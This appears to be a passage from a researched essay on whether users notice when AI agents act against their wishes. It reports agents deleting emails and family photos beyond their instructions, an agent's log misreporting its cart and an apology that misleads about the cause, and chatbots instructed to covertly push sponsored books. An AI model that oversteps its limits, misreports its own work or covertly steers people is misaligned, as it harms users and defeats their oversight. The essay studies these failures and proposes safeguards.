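The agent gave a different account. When Yue later asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. This reply is poor evidence of the cause, because her question had just told the agent what the rule was, and a language model can write a convincing apology whether or not the rule was in its context during the deletions. Anyone who relied on the agent's explanation might conclude that it had disobeyed the instruction, when the instruction had actually been lost from its context.

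The agent also wrote the rule into its permanent memory file. The rule may now survive the next compaction, but the model still has to read the file and follow it. Read-only access to the inbox would have protected her emails even if the agent had lost everything she told it.

An expert noticed this failure almost immediately but could prevent only part of the damage. If she had been asleep, or if the agent had not announced its steps, she would probably have found out from the state of her inbox. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a survey of such failures, describes a similar case in which a user asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, to tidy a desktop. The user could not see which files it was removing, and found out when a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared.

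### When the agent's own report is wrong

Many agents list their steps so that users can check them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Magentic-UI shows its plan, actions, screenshots and summaries, and asks before doing anything irreversible.

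In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used an agent to run three tasks at once: putting a pizza in a shopping cart, collecting all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine, the recipe task in five of ten and the aquarium task in ten of 12. These errors got through even though participants could watch the browser, read every step and change the plan.

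In the one failure with the pizza, the log misled the participant, who had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes a similar mistake, in which an agent put a medium latte in the cart after writing in its reasoning that it had added a large one. That study's participant had not switched on previews of the agent's actions and didn't notice that it had also added four croissants.

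Anyone who looked at the cart could have caught these errors, but some errors are invisible without special knowledge. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* cites a login check written by the agent of Lovable, a service that builds apps from a description. The check let in people it should have blocked, and it went into more than 170 apps before anyone noticed. The apps' owners could have logged in themselves without finding anything wrong, because the check still worked for people who were allowed in.

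Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then looked for a better way to present the steps. In a second study, another 12 participants judged finished answers using a flowchart, a list of citations, or a summary of the task's requirements. They found the most errors with the requirements summary and the fewest with the flowchart. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. The traveller might make the same mistake if she saw a log of her agent comparing forty flights and sorting them by price. She might not ask how long the cheapest journey took, because the process would look sensible.

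For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have failed to detect a modest gain in accuracy.

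Participants also changed their minds about what counted as a correct answer while the agent was working. This fits Slovic's evidence that people form some preferences only when they have to choose. So even with a perfect record of the original instruction, a reviewer could not always tell whether the user ended up with what she wanted.

### A worse deal that looks fair

A user who checks her cart may find the right item and still have paid too much for it. Anthropic came across this problem in Project Deal, a trading experiment with 69 employees that it published in April 2026. Each employee had a $100 budget, and nobody could step in once the agents began to bargain. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

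Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, but only one counted. In the real market and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. Because the same belongings were on sale in all four, Anthropic could compare the prices. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for an item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, which are sizable differences given the median price of $12.

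Afterwards, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant the deal favoured neither side. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Participants also ranked the four sets of deals their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

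The fairness ratings are less surprising given that a seller might reasonably consider both $38 and $65 fair for a broken bike. To know that $38 was a poor result, he would have to know what a better agent could have got from the same buyer. The rankings are a better test, because participants saw all four results before they answered. But each result was a mixture of different goods, and people may care more about getting a book they wanted than about saving two dollars. The sample of 28 people was also too small to rule out that users have some ability to tell the difference.

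Users could also wrongly credit their bargaining instructions for a good result. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the instruction had no significant effect on what sellers received. It also didn't help them sell more items or help buyers who gave it pay less.

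In one obvious mismatch, an agent bought its user the exact snowboard he already owned. Claude had interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes, and the interview evidently didn't cover everything they owned. The user would have noticed the problem immediately if the agent had shown him the snowboard before agreeing to buy it.

Anthropic studied its own staff and its own models. The participants had volunteered and probably knew more about AI than most people do, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. The gap between the models appeared in the two mixed markets, where no goods changed hands, so nobody lost money to a stronger agent. The price differences are still fairly convincing because the company assigned the models at random, but the evidence that people don't notice them is weaker.

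### Recommendations that serve a sponsor

A larger experiment tested directly whether people notice an agent working for someone else. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers each choose an e-book to receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

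Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. The detection score in the table is the share of each participant's named books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
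| Chatbot that put them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Those who noticed usually identified the books it had promoted correctly, so the difficulty was suspecting the chatbot at all. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but the chatbot still steered many people, and even fewer of them noticed.

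The result with labels suggests that disclosure may not be enough. Participants knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some books and could see which ones, but more than half chose a sponsored book. The difference from the version without labels was small enough to be due to chance.

Whether the chatbot worked against what people wanted is less clear. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so the promoted books were no worse on average than the others. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had tried to persuade kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship and repeated the offer, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points. Some people may have come to want a book because the chatbot recommended it. But a real sponsor would pay to promote the books that earn it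 the most, and people who missed the steering in this study would probably miss it then too.

### What users would need to see

How well people notice a mismatch depends largely on what they can compare the result with. They can compare a snowboard with the one they own, and an email with what they meant to write. But to catch a false report, they have to check what actually happened, and to recognise a poor price, they need to know that a better one was available.

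| Mismatch | Do users notice? | What would reveal it in time |
|---|---|---|
| An unwanted item or a badly worded message | Usually, once they see it | The exact item or final text, before the agent buys or sends |
| An extra file, purchase or deletion | Sometimes, often afterwards | A list of everything the agent will change, including things outside the task |
| A false report of what the agent did | Often not, if they rely on the report | The actual state of the cart, folder or account |
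| A worse price or a sponsored choice | Rarely | The alternatives, and what another agent would have found |

A preview helps most with the first two rows. Of the 20 students in the OpenClaw study, 15 asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. Pochampally and colleagues note that an agent can't easily preview a long task in full, because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. They would show the preview once preparation is done, just before an irreversible step. For less serious steps, they suggest a running list of the files the agent opens or changes, though users will ignore a list that gets too long.

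A log should be organised around what the user asked for. Mittal and colleagues recommend grouping an agent's actions by goal instead of by time, and adding screenshots or a short replay so that users don't have to trust the agent's summary. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that users also need to know what the agent looked for and didn't find, and which sources it never opened. For the flight, the line "Visa rules for the connecting airport: not checked" would be more useful to the traveller than a list of forty flights the agent had compared.

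Ordinary software should make as many of the comparisons as possible, since people miss errors even in a clear log. If the order was for one large latte and the cart contains a medium latte and four croissants, a program that reads the cart directly from the shop can find both mistakes by comparing it with the order. One programmer surveyed by Mittal and colleagues also checks the result directly. After an agent changed too much, the programmer stopped trusting its summaries and now reviews the actual code changes before accepting them.

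Neither a preview nor a log can show the traveller that another agent would have found a cheaper ticket. Suppose, with invented figures, that her agent pays $20 more per trip on average than a rival would, and that this difference has a standard deviation of $100 across trips. She would need to compare about 200 trips, or 50 years of travel at four trips a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

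In one day, an independent auditor could send both agents the same 200 requests and compare the tickets they proposed, without buying any. The requests would have to look like those of ordinary customers, so that a provider could not give the auditor better service than everyone else.
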